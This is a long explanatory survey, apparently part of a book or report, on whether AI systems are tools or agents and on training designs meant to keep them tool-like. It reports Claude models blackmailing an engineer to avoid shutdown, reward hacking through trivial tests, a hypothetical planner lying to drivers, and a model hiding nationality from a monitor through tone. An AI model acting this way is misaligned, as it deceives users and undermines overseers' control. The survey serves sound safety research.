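Researchers have started to study which training conditions make such traits spread. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduce a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and test it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

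A simple count may explain this. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks. In 10 per cent of attempts, it tries a trick specific to that environment, such as editing a particular file. In another 1 per cent, it works out what the grader rewards. Both approaches have the same success rate.

| Number of environments | Uses of each local trick | Uses of reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
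| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |

With one environment, the trick gets ten times as much reinforcement as the general approach. Each trick gets only a tenth as much as the general approach when there are a hundred environments, because the model practises each trick in only one of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more detailed toy model. Enough variety in training could make reasoning about reward dominant, however rare it was at the start. We can't work out from a toy model how much variety that would take in a real system.

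This is compatible with the CoinRun experiments, even though more varied levels there made the program better at pursuing the coin its designers cared about. In both cases, variety weakened strategies that work only in some situations, such as always going right. Pleasing the grader earns reward in every environment that has a grader. Serving the user earns reward as reliably only if the grader never makes a mistake, so variety helps most when developers have also made the rewards accurate.

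### Imitation and the effect of reasons

A model can come to behave as though it had goals even without being trained on reward. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that learns to imitate human writing plausibly learns to imitate human drives too, including self-preservation. They think training on people's approval then makes the problem worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

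In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer who was about to shut them down. Rewards might have accidentally encouraged this behaviour, during either safety training or training for other abilities. Or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned from text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

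Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the misbehaviour was largely due to a gap between the safety training and the blackmail scenario. The training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the scenario gave the model tools and left it to act alone. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was partly continuing a story about a character. Further training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

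They then compared ways of correcting Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI passing up a similar chance to misbehave | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |

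The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, so the reasons seem to have made most of the difference. Another set of examples, less similar to the test, supported the same conclusion. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as training on roughly 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. The model misbehaved about 1 per cent of the time when the researchers included this step and 19 per cent of the time when they left it out.

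These experiments count against the simple view that imitation produces tools and reward produces agents. The blackmail came largely from imitation, and a form of imitation largely removed it. On Butlin's view, a model that blackmails someone because characters in stories do so is not pursuing a goal of its own, but the engineer would have as much reason to worry as if it were.

The experiments are weaker evidence that reward for long tasks is harmless. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reward can't have been the source of the problem, partly because their models' behaviour kept improving during later reinforcement learning. But in the runs that tested whether the improvements would last, they used tasks aimed at harmlessness, because these were the most likely to reduce misbehaviour. A run that rewarded only finished software might have had a different effect. They acknowledge that their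 methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

Reward can also improve a model's character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from fields such as health and education. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including tests outside those fields, and the improvements lasted when people tried to undermine them. So good behaviour can spread beyond the tasks where it is rewarded, as misbehaviour did in the cheating experiment. What developers reward therefore matters at least as much as whether they use reward.

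### Selection after release

Developers can also select models by what happens after release, with or without a reward formula. Suppose a company offers four versions of the coding model each month, keeps the one that customers use most, and builds the next four from it. After a few years, the surviving model will have some features because they kept customers. A model can keep customers by writing good software, or by writing software that only it can easily maintain, which makes switching to a rival expensive.

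This fits Millikan's account of proper functions better than ordinary training does. The company actually copies the successful version, and the copies exist because earlier versions kept customers. Making customers dependent could therefore become a proper function of the model's programming style, even if nobody at the company intended it or knew about it. Selection also isn't limited to effects within an episode, so a consequence that takes six months to appear can still influence which version survives.

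Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training partly by requiring that the results of using a model's outputs provide no training signal and play no part in choosing its successors. Most companies' practice is far from this, since they are unlikely to ignore which of their products people like.

Selection after release could also have lasting effects because new models may resemble old ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the standards of behaviour companies set for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. Companies write these standards with the near future in mind. OpenAI, for instance, says its standards are meant for models up to three months ahead. If Forethought is right, a behaviour that helped sell one model could persist in later models long after customers stopped caring about it.

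There is much less evidence about this kind of selection than about reinforcement learning, and choosing between a few versions shapes a model slowly. A choice among four versions conveys at most two bits of information, as much as two yes-or-no answers, so a year of monthly choices conveys at most 24 bits. A reinforcement learning run can use thousands of graded attempts in an afternoon. But a company can remove this limit by turning its users' reactions into rewards, which makes every conversation a graded attempt. The model could then learn how people respond to it, just as a coding agent learns how a computer responds to its commands.

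## Proposals that keep AI a tool by restricting what it does

Developers who worry about what a model has become through training can limit what it can do without changing the training. Under the best-known limit, the system only gives advice, and a person takes every action.

### Calculate and display

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this limit in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build a safe superhuman agent. The relevant part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky argues that the program has no reason to trick the driver because it is not trying to maximise any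 single quantity.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of the action and its alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software allowed this. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its top answers with their scores. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing and scoring possible actions before taking one. He concluded that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

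Karnofsky's tool differs from what the Singularity Institute called an *oracle*, an AI with its own goals that people confine and question. His tool has no goals, so people don't need to confine it.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that scoring options well may require gathering data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed. If more data would help, it outputs a request for that data with the reasons, and people can gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that have proved safe. Others had told him that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them.

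### Why displaying a plan is harder than it sounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, made four points in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), one of which was that a tool would not make the Institute's work pointless. He argued that an advanced planner needs a model of the world and has to identify its user within that model, whether or not it acts. He added that someone who can work out how to sell more oranges can also work out how to sell more bananas.

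His second point was that showing someone a plan involves several unsolved problems, though it sounds simple. Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicted the outcome of every possible action and reported the best one. No program can check every action, so a real one must search selectively, and what it finds will depend on how it searches as well as on what the user wants. The sketch also leaves out how the program would understand the user's wishes, predict outcomes or explain its answer. Explanation is difficult even in chess, where the only justification IBM's Deep Blue could give for moving a pawn was a tree of billions of possible continuations.

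If the developers reward explanations that people can understand, they must still decide what makes an explanation good, and Yudkowsky argued that the obvious standards all fail. Rewarding good outcomes can favor a false explanation that leads the user to do the right thing. Rewarding accuracy may favor predictions that come true because the user hears them. One reader imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain, so the patient gives up and dies, which makes the reply accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

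Yudkowsky also denied that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing tools, since leading AI researchers had each proposed some other "obvious" solution. He added that most software doesn't advise anyone. For example, a car applies its stability control without asking the driver. He said that probably his most important point was that judging which AI designs are safer requires specialised skills that take years to develop. He therefore thought the choice between tools and agents should fall to specialists who understand exactly what people gain by routing a plan through a human. He admitted that he hadn't made much progress on stating this precisely.

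The point about explanations is the most serious for Karnofsky, but it doesn't apply to every tool. Google Maps draws a blue line along the chosen roads by a fixed rule, whatever effect the line has on the driver. This works because drivers can read a map, but a fixed rule would not work for explaining a plan to reform a health service. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that such a plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory or sending a certain email, and people could judge it only by the summary. The standard for a good summary then has to serve the same function as an agent's goals. Developers can't easily test that standard by having people compare summaries, because those people don't know what the plans would do.

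Armstrong did see one advantage in a tool. An agent could carry out a plan that began by killing people one at a time, whereas humans following the same plan would stop after the first death or two. But if the system scores plans by their results, it will favour plans that nobody wants to stop, including plans that are merely seductive. It may also favour plans that use the system itself, since the AI may be its owner's most effective resource, as *Tools want to become agents* (2014) observes.

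### A route planner that steers traffic

These arguments assume a superintelligent planner, but a very simple one can show the same problem. Suppose a company's route planner can only display routes and travel times, and the drivers decide where to go. Each driver enters a deadline, and the company trains the planner by giving it a point for every driver who arrives early.

Every morning 1,000 drivers use it to get into the city. Of these, 600 have 35 minutes to get there and 400 have 50 minutes. A side road takes 45 minutes however many people use it. The motorway slows down as it fills:

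motorway time in minutes = 20 + (number of drivers ÷ 50)

If the planner displays true times, everyone takes the motorway. With all 1,000 cars on it, the motorway takes 40 minutes, which is still faster than the side road. The 400 drivers with time to spare arrive early, and the other 600 are late. The planner can do better by telling the 400 that an accident has blocked the motorway.

| What the planner displays | Motorway | Side road | Early arrivals |
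|---|---|---|---|
| True times | 1,000 drivers, 40 minutes | No drivers, 45 minutes | 400 |
| A false delay, shown to the 400 | 600 drivers, 32 minutes | 400 drivers, 45 minutes | 1,000 |

The lie is necessary, because drivers who saw that the motorway took only 32 minutes would switch back to it. The lie even reduces total driving time, from 40,000 minutes to 37,200. A city could aim for the same result openly by charging a toll, but here 400 people take the slower road believing it is faster.

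Whether training would produce this lie depends on how the company assigns credit. If each display is credited only for that driver's own arrival, lying to someone with 50 minutes gains nothing, since that person would be early on either road. If all displays share credit for the morning's total, the lie raises that total by keeping the motorway clear for others. On Butlin's view, the first kind of training presents a series of bandit problems and produces no agent. The second kind does produce an agent, because it teaches the planner to give advice now for the sake of the traffic later, although that agent can only change what is on a screen.

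The answer differs under the other views. If a system's makers and users decide whether it is a tool, the planner is one, and the lie is a malfunction because the company wanted to help drivers. If only self-maintaining systems are agents, the planner isn't one, since it loses nothing when people are late. Kenton and colleagues' test would require changing the roads, for example by widening the motorway so that everyone could use it and still be early. If the planner then stopped inventing accidents, that would be evidence that it had been lying to get people there on time.

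Karnofsky would not call this planner a tool, because it learned from its reward to maximise something. Limiting a system to a display therefore isn't enough to make it a tool by his definition. Karnofsky had in mind software in which programmers had written the scoring and display by hand. When training produces those parts, developers also need to restrict the training, as Bengio and colleagues propose in their Scientist AI design.

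Some existing systems that only display options already learn from outcomes. YouTube shows people a list of videos and leaves the choice to them. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a person would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new system's lead researcher said in 2019 that it was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and that it could lead users "toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Gwern suspects that Google Maps is a "secret agent" too, because Google presumably tests different versions on its users and keeps those that people use most.

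Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests a way to remove the incentive to lie. Developers can score advice in either of two ways:

score by results = P(followed) × value if followed + P(ignored) × value if ignored

score if accepted = value if followed

A more persuasive display can raise the score by results because it makes people more likely to follow the advice. The score if accepted is calculated as if they do follow it, so a more persuasive display can't raise it. Under the score if accepted, the planner might still recommend the side road to the 400 for everyone else's benefit, but inventing an accident wouldn't raise its score.

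This is harder to do than it looks. A company might try counting only the drivers who followed the advice. The planner could then improve its average by discouraging drivers who were going to be late from following its advice, for instance by showing them absurd routes. The company would have to estimate, perhaps in a simulator, what would have happened if every driver had followed the advice. Drexler also warns that competition may work against honest advisers, because the advice that sells best is often the most appealing.

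### Why agents might displace tools

Gwern argues more broadly that agents will outcompete tools, even if people can make tools safe, because agents are more useful and learn better.

Part of the advantage of acting without human approval is speed. If approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall pace. Human contributions can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and computers play in teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that people seldom want advice for its own sake. They want directions, for example, in order to reach a destination.

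A less familiar argument is that agents learn better than tools because they can choose what data to learn from. A robot arm learning to grip a cup from a record of random movements has almost nothing to imitate, because almost none of the movements end in a grip. An arm that tries its best guess, sees what happens and tries again can make progress. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman only by playing against itself. Even a program that sorts photographs learns faster if it can choose which ones to have labelled. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting helps should do at least as well as any tool, since it can always refrain from acting.

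The proof concerns how well a system scores. It does not cover the damage the system might do while learning, or if its score is a poor guide to what people want. The other examples show that choosing helps learning, but choosing a photograph is a very mild action, and AlphaGo's games against itself took place inside a computer. A system could do all of this during training and afterwards only display its conclusions. So the argument supports outcome-based training better than it supports letting the trained system act in the world. This is still a problem for Karnofsky's proposal, because a company that keeps to the display limit but wants the best possible adviser has a reason to train it on results, and may end up with something like the lying route planner.

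### Many bounded services

Drexler would let AI systems act, but only on tasks limited in scope and duration. He proposes many AI services, each with its own task, instead of one system that can do anything. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could improve rapidly without any system rewriting itself.

Translation is his model case. A superb translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and human psychology. But its task ends with the last sentence of the document, so it would gain nothing by acquiring more computers or preventing people from switching it off. Training that rewards efficiency would tend to remove such wasted effort. Larger jobs can be divided among several services. To design an aircraft part, one service would discuss the client's needs, another would turn them into a technical specification, and others would propose designs and test them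 in simulation. Engineers would then decide what to build.

Reinforcement learning has a place in this scheme. Drexler stresses that the training system, which gives rewards, is separate from the product, which need not seek them. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that the product won't seek rewards, since Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. Drexler also describes a hypothetical case in which developers give a system free access to the internet and train it to increase the money in certain accounts. It could bet that a share price would fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make it fall. The task has no natural limit, so even very harmful steps might help the system do it.

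On Butlin's view, many of Drexler's services would be agents with small goals, because they would learn to take early steps for the sake of later ones. If agency depends on how a system is best modelled, the whole collection is a harder case, because it might pursue a result that no single service pursues. Drexler argues that competing services need not add up to a single agent, but he expects the collection to show what he calls *tropisms*, after the way plants grow towards light. Services that people find useful survive and attract resources, so the whole economy of services tends to preserve itself and expand although no part of it plans to. Supporters of the self-maintenance view would presumably deny that this makes any one service an agent, since people do the work of keeping it going. But this kind of selection after release could give a coding model the function of making customers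 depend on it, and limiting the length of each task would not prevent that.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with correctly predicting, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. Drexler was less accurate about how companies would build these services. He expected broad abilities to come from combining specialised parts, but a single language model now translates, writes programs and discusses philosophy.

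### Defining a tool by control

More recent proposals define tools by whether people can control them. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark proposed tool AI as an alternative to a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. He defines tool AI as any system that people can control and that helps them reach particular goals. Self-driving cars qualify, and so does current military AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. AGI doesn't qualify because nobody knows how to control it, but it would if somebody found out how.

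Tegmark wants governments to require numerical evidence of safety, as they do for aircraft. He says jet engines fail less than once per million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that an AI system is this reliable, a company would have to run it for about three million hours without a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel could do that in 125 days. But they would share the same weights, so a situation missing from the tests might make them all fail at once.

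One reader objected that Tegmark had changed the meaning of "tool AI", which most people take to mean something like a hammer that does nothing unasked. The reader argued that Tegmark's definition ignores agency, so an independent agent would count as a tool if people could control it "in some sense", and the proposal amounts to building AI safely. The reader was right about the usual meaning, since the forum LessWrong defines tool AI by contrast with an agent that has "its own action and goal-seeking behavior".

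Tegmark had already told this reader that he chose control deliberately. An AI system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standards, so its makers could not release it. The company would have to prove that the system met the standards, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. When someone else pointed out that a controllable assistant could still help a user write dangerous code, he replied that reasonable standards would also ban completely unrestricted assistants.

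This is a good defence of the policy, but it doesn't answer the objection to the word "tool". A well-trained guard dog is controllable and still has goals. None of the four views makes control the test of agency. On Butlin's view, a self-driving car that learned by trial and error could be an agent even if its passengers could reliably stop it. Still, a test of control would give supervisors the information they most need, which is how the system will respond when they correct it. A regulator could ask for evidence of that without first deciding whether the car is a tool.

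The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, uses "tool" in a sense closer to its ordinary meaning. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at levels that match or exceed those of the best humans. A tool may have high levels of one or two of these properties, but not all three. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. AlphaGo is extremely capable, but only at Go. A system that could advise on any subject but never acted would be general and intelligent without being autonomous, much like Karnofsky's tool. Aguirre thinks systems with two of the properties need careful management, and governments should prevent the development of full AGI, partly by capping the computing power companies may use.

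AlphaGo shows how far this approach departs from the view that learning creates goals. It learned by playing whole games and choosing moves for the sake of later ones, so Butlin would have good reason to call it an agent, but Aguirre lists it among the least problematic systems. Both could be right, because a program whose only goal is to win at Go threatens nobody, and its danger would depend on what else it could do. Aguirre also says that tools can be dangerous, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

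Aguirre's chapter *Engineering the future* also proposes joining several limited parts into a system that is general and highly capable as a whole, with people monitoring how the parts work together. This resembles Drexler's design, and the whole system differs from AGI mainly in its low autonomy. A developer can easily add autonomy with a scaffold that runs the commands an adviser suggests. Aguirre recognises this problem and asks that any autonomous system come with a guarantee, by which he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematicians and AI systems will eventually be able to prove, for instance, that a person can always shut a system down. Such proofs are now possible only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

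### What companies have built

As of late 2026, leading models work as agents and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single product is now close to having all three of Aguirre's properties. Karnofsky's default picture of advanced AI, a program that displays its results and waits, has turned out to be wrong. Gwern's prediction about the market has been much more accurate. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that companies build agents because their customers want them.

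Customers save little time if they must check every action a system proposes. Suppose a coding agent needs 500 commands to finish a job. If a programmer spent one minute checking each command, the checks alone would take more than eight hours, about as long as doing the work by hand. The programmer would probably start to approve commands without reading them, and the system would then effectively be acting on its own, even if it was still called a display-only tool. Gwern expects this to happen because people check a system less as they come to trust it more.

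The success of agents shows what companies prefer when few rules restrict them, not that tools are impossible. A company can still have the same model propose each command for approval. Regulators already keep many profitable products, such as untested drugs, off the market, and Tegmark and Aguirre are asking for rules of that kind.

The market also hasn't shown whether an adviser must be less intelligent than an agent, because companies have had little reason to find out how good a display-only system could be. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting text, without acting on anything, which counts against the strongest version of Gwern's claim. But developers then improved them with reinforcement learning, and even the distilled copies of DeepSeek's R1 learned from a model that had been trained by trial and error.

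Drexler also predicted that people would hand over decisions where speed matters, such as steering a missile or trading shares, but keep the big strategic choices, because these allow time to think and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This prediction remains open, and day-long programming tasks don't test it. If he is right, a minister might one day choose among five policies that an AI has drawn up. Like the drivers, the minister would be free to choose, but would depend on the system for an honest account of what each option would lead to.

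## Proposals that keep AI a tool by restricting how it is trained

The lying route planner could only display text. It learned to lie because its reward depended on what drivers did after reading the display. A company that wants an honest adviser could therefore change what the training rewards without changing what the system can do.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

The mildest change, called *process supervision*, is to reward each sound step in a model's work and not only the final result. This can catch errors that don't affect the result, just as a teacher who reads a pupil's working can spot two mistakes that cancel out.

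In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tried both approaches on school arithmetic problems. People marked the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions written by a language model. A second model learned from these marks to score single steps, and its scores then guided the first model's training. The table shows how often the trained models gave a wrong answer, and how often their right answers were reached through faulty reasoning.

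| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people, then reward for right answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Solutions written by people, then reward for sound steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only correct answers left many bad arguments in place. But nearly all the improvement in reasoning came from starting with human-written solutions, and rewarding steps afterwards added nothing. The figures for faulty steps are also rough, because the people marking them often disagreed.

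The following year, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger experiment at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems, and a grading model learned from the labels. When the grader picked the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On recent school and competition exams it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 per cent for a grader that had learned only from final answers. Lightman and colleagues concluded that the safer method did not reduce performance, at least in mathematics. But they never used the grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they did not test whether step labels produce better-behaved models.

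Most developers have since chosen to reward results instead of steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on final results alone, and that feedback on steps can make a model's reasoning needlessly long. Results are easy to score when a program can check them. Rewards for steps are harder to collect and, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), easier for a model to hack if developers specify them badly.

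Rewarding individual steps doesn't stop a model from learning to plan ahead, either. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a version in which training credits each word with the rewards for its own step and every later step. A step that earns little can therefore still become more common if it helps later steps earn more.

### Limiting how far ahead reward looks

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed cutting that link. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit each step only with its own reward, plus a supervisor's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

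ordinary credit = reward for this step + rewards for later steps

MONA credit = reward for this step + supervisor's approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In the example of the coin and the door, it amounts to setting γ to 0, so the chest's reward never passes back to the door. A supervisor who knows about the chest can still give the door an approval score of 9, and the program will learn to go through it. If no supervisor knows about the chest, the program will keep taking the coin.

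Suppose a coding model must first write tests for a task and then write a program that passes them. A grader checks that the tests are correct but not that they are thorough. With some invented scores, the two methods credit the tests as follows:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Ordinary credit for tests | MONA credit for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
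| Too easy | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests because they lead to higher reward in later steps. MONA removes this incentive, although the grader still can't distinguish easy tests from other tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. Under ordinary training it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

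In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training produced a model that hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound, but warned that the margin "needs careful consideration" for an English teacher with identical finances. Changing only the nationality made this model's decisions much less accurate. The change made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which did about as well as possible without using nationality.

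The third experiment used a simple grid with two blocks. A program earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. When trained to maximize reward far enough into the future, the program learned to obstruct the camera and push in both blocks. With MONA, it pushed in only one, as intended. When the researchers made the supervisor's estimates less accurate, the program needed to look somewhat further ahead to do well, but it could still do so without cheating.

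These results depend on supervisors judging a step before they see how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made, the model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model can still pass tests by writing a program that prints the expected answers, or mislead a supervisor about the step it is taking now. Developers also have to choose steps small enough to judge, and the model may never learn a good plan that supervisors fail to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model trained with MONA would learn anything like the AlphaGo move that baffled expert players. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

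On a theory of selected effects, the function of an early step under MONA is to win approval rather than to bring about the later result. Longer-term purposes come from the supervisor, which keeps the model closer to a tool, although the model still learns to please the supervisor.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to remove that kind of reward too. In February 2025, he and his colleagues proposed the *Scientist AI* in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*. The system would explain the world without trying to change it, and it could check what other AI systems propose to do. They expected it to become more capable and safer with more data and computing power.

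LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is now developing the idea. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the range of actions a system can take. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. They define goals more broadly than Butlin does. If developers gave double weight to an image classifier's mistakes about one category, Fornasiere and colleagues would say that the classifier had a preference, but Butlin would still not say that it was pursuing a goal.

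The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Bengio and colleagues describe how to train it and argue mathematically that it would be safe. Their first requirement is to separate claims from facts. Suppose a company's press release says that a drug lowers blood pressure. The predictor's training data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the claim is false. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to write sentences like the one in the press release. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would go into the predictor's data as facts.

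The truth of the claim then becomes something for the predictor to infer. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from some starting assumptions and all the recorded evidence. Suppose the drug starts with an even chance of working. The company would almost certainly praise it if it worked (95 per cent), but would probably praise it anyway (80 per cent). The press release therefore adds little:

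0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

An independent trial is better evidence. If a good result has an 80 per cent chance when the drug works and a 5 per cent chance when it doesn't, a good result raises the probability that the drug works to 0.95. A thousand copies of the press release would add almost nothing, because they all have the same source.

Nobody can calculate such a posterior for every question, so the predictor approximates it. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for the evidence, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Whenever somebody has made a claim, the Explainer must include, as one possible explanation, that the claim is true. This trains the predictor to estimate whether statements are true in fields where the data contain few direct measurements.

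The separation is meant to prevent a model from taking on the goals of the people whose writing it learns from. Kutasov and colleagues' experiments traced Claude's blackmail largely to imitation, which suggests that this is a real problem. But Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the data must achieve without giving an algorithm for doing it. They also want to train the predictor from a random start, so their safety argument wouldn't cover an existing language model that a company converted.

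### Consequence-invariant training

The second requirement is that nothing in consequence-invariant training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. The predictor can still learn to predict those effects. For example, it may learn that a gloomy forecast would cause a bank run, but training must not favour it for causing or preventing one.

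Bengio and colleagues also express the requirement as a symmetry. Suppose two futures are equally likely given the past, such as a coin landing heads or tails. If swapping them would change how training treats a predictor, training favours one of them and violates the requirement.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast can change the odds of each move. A predictor that treats up and down symmetrically can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −5. The symmetry rules out many targets in this way, but the predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

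Butlin says that learning creates goals when it favours outputs for what they make possible later, and this design removes that kind of learning. The predictor's settings would have the function of fitting the evidence, much as AlexNet's have the function of classifying pictures. If one of the predictor's mistakes started a bank run, it would do so by chance, like the dirt that happens to work as a valve. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a reader similarly says that such a predictor's behaviour "wasn't selected to be effective at causing certain outcomes". The reader grants, though, that nobody understands training well enough to rule out an agent arising by accident.

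### The guardrail and the safety bound

A scaffold decides which of the predictor's answers to release. Before releasing one, it asks the predictor how likely some specified harm would be if it gave the answer and if it stayed silent. It withholds the answer if:

log-odds of harm after answering − log-odds of harm after silence ≥ α

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and the designers choose the threshold α. This check, called a *guardrail*, takes consequences into account, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

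The guardrail relies on the same predictor that it is checking. A predictor could therefore be dangerous if it kept underestimating the harm its answers would do. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They prove that, at every stage of training:

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

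R_shell is defined by sorting all the predictors that random initial settings could produce into bands by their *loss*, which here measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can make such predictors a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. If training can instead make them a billion times more common, the bound is 1, which places no limit on the chance.

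The proof itself is short and needs little more than a finite C_bad. To conclude that a real system would be safe, Bengio and colleagues also have to assume that:

- dangerous predictors are very rare at every level of loss;
- training that ignores consequences doesn't concentrate on them by accident;
- nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the predictor's effects;
- the guardrail would be good enough if the predictor matched the posterior exactly, even after many answers that each add a little risk.

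They exclude harm from people who misuse an honest predictor and from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude hostile questions, groups of interacting predictors, and agents that developers build around the predictor.

### Are dangerous predictors rare?

The case for rarity is that serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of them, or 10,000 messages in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be:

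(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They say that this is only an illustration, and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But mistakes by the same network often share a cause. If one predictor in a hundred fails to recognise slow manipulation, each of those predictors might make all 10,000 mistakes, and the dangerous share would be close to one in a hundred. They acknowledge a related problem in the paper's appendix, which is that the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions in which predictors can vary widely with little change in loss.

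Researchers can't calculate either factor in practice. They could search for dangerous predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for anyone who rejects the rarity claim. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe if the guardrail would be adequate for the posterior. This argument applies only in the limit, which no predictor that a company actually uses will reach.

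### Hidden goals

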